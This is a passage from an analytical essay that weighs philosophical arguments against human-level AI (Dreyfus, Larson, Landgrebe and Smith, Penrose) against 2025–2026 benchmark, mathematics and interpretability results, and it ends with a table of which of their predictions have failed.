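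The lower figure is the right one for comparing one company's model with another's. But the argument against human-level programs covers all programs, including a model combined with its harness, so the 99.9% counts here unless OpenAI tailored those features to this test. Developers may also have trained their models on home-made games of the same type. Such tuning might explain some of the rapid rise, but it wouldn't give a model the solutions to games it had never seen.

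The prediction has therefore failed on this test. Landgrebe and Smith can fairly say that the foundation has not yet renewed the test, and that models may do badly again when it does. Jaeger and his colleagues could add that a grid with a few controls is a small world, even if the player has to discover its rules.

AI systems have improved just as fast at mathematics. Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a benchmark run by the research organization Epoch AI, contains problems hard enough to take specialists weeks. In July 2025 the best score was about 5%. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems and then solved the only one that no AI had yet solved. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to many of its problems, so contamination is possible.

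A proof of a new theorem avoids this difficulty, because the training data can't contain a proof that nobody has written. On 6 October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, as Gödel's clerk could. This check doesn't establish whether a theorem is interesting, or whether its formal version matches the intended statement. OpenAI warns that the results without Lean proofs may contain errors, and outside mathematicians have hardly had time to read them. But if the checked proofs are new, a program has produced a good deal of mathematics that it can't have copied.

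A computer can check whether a proof is correct, which makes mathematics unusually well suited to training and testing programs. Research in other fields has no such check. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An agent here is a language model that can use a computer and work through many steps on its own. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with another company's model had a similar outcome on one of the papers.

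Two papers are a small sample, and NeurIPS rejects about three-quarters of submissions, nearly all of them written by people. Stronger models have come out since. Still, the agents succeeded at the part of the work that others can specify and test, and fell short on a question that nobody had fully spelled out, which is where Dreyfus would have expected them to have trouble.

### Whether the human level has been reached

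*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a February 2026 *Nature* comment by Chen, Belkin and colleagues, answers yes. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they conclude that by reasonable standards "we have artificial systems that are generally intelligent". They assume that people have general intelligence and argue that machines should be judged by the same standards. Their evidence includes Turing test results, high-level performance in mathematics, science and programming, and some literary texts that readers preferred to those of human experts.

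Chen and colleagues were arguing against a common view. They cite a March 2025 survey in which 76% of leading AI researchers thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, though these researchers could still expect AGI from another method. Chen and colleagues also complain, with some justification, about critics whose hypotheses "retreat before each new success" and who always predict failure just beyond what machines have achieved.

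But a month after the comment appeared, the best of the supposedly human-level models scored 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3, although people could solve all its games without instructions. Chen and colleagues could reply that general intelligence comes in degrees and that people also have gaps. That may justify calling a system generally intelligent, but it doesn't show that the system can do everything people can do about as well as they can.

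"Human-level" also covers many different abilities. Present models have broader knowledge than any person, but were recently worse than most people at learning a simple game. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether they are above or below the human level overall.

*Nature* also published critical replies. In *AI and the human mind*, Vannacci (2026) objects to comparing people and language models by their outputs, as if both were black boxes. He argues that nobody fully understands how human minds produce behaviour, but people built language models, and statistical token prediction is enough to explain what they do. He says AGI may be possible, but establishing it would require evidence that a system's behaviour goes beyond what its known mechanism can explain.

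No program could meet this standard, because every program's behaviour follows from its instructions and its input. Brains might not meet it for much longer either. If neuroscientists one day explained everything people do by the known workings of neurons, it would be odd to conclude that people had never been intelligent. "It predicts tokens" also explains less than Vannacci suggests, because it only describes what training rewarded. GPT-J and Haiku were both trained to predict tokens, but it took months of research to find out how they add.

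Another reply, *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence* (2026), raises the concern that behavioural tests may reward pattern matching. This is a serious concern about any particular test, and the remedy is to use problems whose patterns the system has not seen. A system that kept solving such problems, across everything people do, would have human-level capability even if it solved them by matching patterns.

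### Whether language models are a non-human route

Someone might accept all these results but deny that they support the reply, arguing that language models don't use a non-human method. They learn from an enormous amount of human writing, and training rewards them for predicting what a person wrote next.

Some of the steps inside present AI systems look like human ones. When asked to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku goes from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the features for Texas with those for California, the answer became Sacramento. When Haiku writes a rhyming couplet, it sometimes picks a word to end the second line before it begins that line, as a human poet might.

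In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (2025), Changde Du and colleagues compared how people and models group things. They gave models three objects at a time, from a collection of 1,854, and asked which was the odd one out. From 4.7 million answers, they worked out 66 dimensions that the models' choices depend on. Many were easy to interpret, and they resembled the dimensions earlier researchers had found in people's choices.

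In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues found that as neural networks get better, they represent things in more similar ways, even when one has learned from pictures and another from text. They suggest that the networks converge because they all learn about the same world. If so, a successful program might resemble people even if it had never read anything people wrote.

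Whether a method is human-like depends on the level of detail. The models in Du's study sort objects much as people do, but a neuron is nothing like a row of numbers in a computer, and nobody adds 36 and 59 by rotating dials. Agreement about which object is the odd one out also reveals little about how the choice was made, just as the clerks' correct answers didn't reveal how they multiplied. Present language models seem to use a mixture of human-like and other methods, in proportions that nobody knows.

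The argument against human-level programs is no stronger if programs turn out to be human-like. A model that did everything people can do would refute the only-way premise if it lacked F, and the barrier premise if it had acquired F from human writing. Convergence of the sort that Huh and colleagues describe would support the only-way premise, because it suggests that very different systems have to end up alike. But it would undermine the barrier premise, because programs are among those systems.

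Language models get most of their knowledge from human writing, so a critic could still say that they borrow their intelligence from people, as Block's table does from those who fill it. This means that they are not evidence that intelligence could arise in machines without people, but it doesn't count against what they can do. People also get most of what they know from other people, and a doctor who learned medicine from books can still cure patients. Developers now also train language models by trial and error on problems with checkable answers. In Go, this kind of training worked better without any human examples, though no one has yet built a general system without them.

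### Which predictions have failed

Some arguments against human-level programs imply definite predictions about what machines will be unable to do. The table shows how these predictions stood in October 2026.

| Prediction | Result so far |
|---|---|
| Digital computers will not cope with everyday language (Dreyfus) | Failed for typed conversation |
| Programs cannot guess at explanations (Larson) | Failed in textbook cases |
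| Nobody can train a program for real conversation (Landgrebe and Smith) | Failed for conversations of 15 minutes |
| Machines will fail when testers use unseen and constantly renewed problems (Landgrebe and Smith) | Failed on unseen problems, with renewal still to come |
| Critical testing will show that AI systems behave differently from people (van Rooij and colleagues) | Stands |
| Sensitive questioning will eventually expose a computer's lack of understanding (Penrose) | Nobody has tested it properly |
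| No machine can look after young children in a playground (Landgrebe and Smith) | Stands |
| No program can match an ideal mathematician (Lucas and Penrose) | No experiment can test it |

The verdict on Larson relies on another of Haiku's answers. Lindsey and colleagues described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with severe pain in her upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly abnormal liver tests, and asked Haiku which one other symptom a doctor should ask about. Haiku answered visual disturbances, which are a sign of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy complication that the question hadn't mentioned. Features for pre-eclampsia had become active inside the network, and when the researchers suppressed them, Haiku instead suggested asking about loss of appetite, which would fit a gall bladder problem. Going from symptoms to an unnamed cause, and from there to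 a useful question, is what Peirce meant by abduction. But this is a standard textbook case, and Larson's challenge was about explanations that nobody has supplied in advance.

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman's claim that algorithms can't find new uses for things is harder to judge. In *Best humans still outperform artificial intelligence in a creative divergent thinking task* (2023), Mika Koivisto and Simone Grassini asked 256 people and three chatbots for creative uses of a rope, a box, a pencil and a candle. The chatbots' ideas got higher ratings on average, though the best human ideas matched or beat them. Psychologists have set this kind of task for decades, so some of the chatbots' ideas may have come from published lists. A fairer test would put a machine in an unfamiliar workshop and give it a job that none of the tools there were made for.

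Van Rooij and colleagues' prediction holds because testers who know what to try can still tell machines from people, as the interrogators who typed nonsense did. But Guerzhoy objects that Van Rooij and colleagues' theorem applies only to arbitrary data. If it also applied to human behaviour, it would be surprising that a trained program could pass for a person in 22 messages.

The prediction about the playground is the most important one that survives, because so much of human life is physical and happens among other people. The results in this section come almost entirely from text, board games and games on a grid. In 2023 *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* proposed an "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial animal has to behave just like a real one. Its example is a beaver building a dam, and no system was then close to passing. Like Turing's original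 game, this test requires a closer resemblance than the reply does. A machine could build the dam in its own way and still have human-level capability, provided it could also find the timber, cope with a flood and notice a child playing too near the water.
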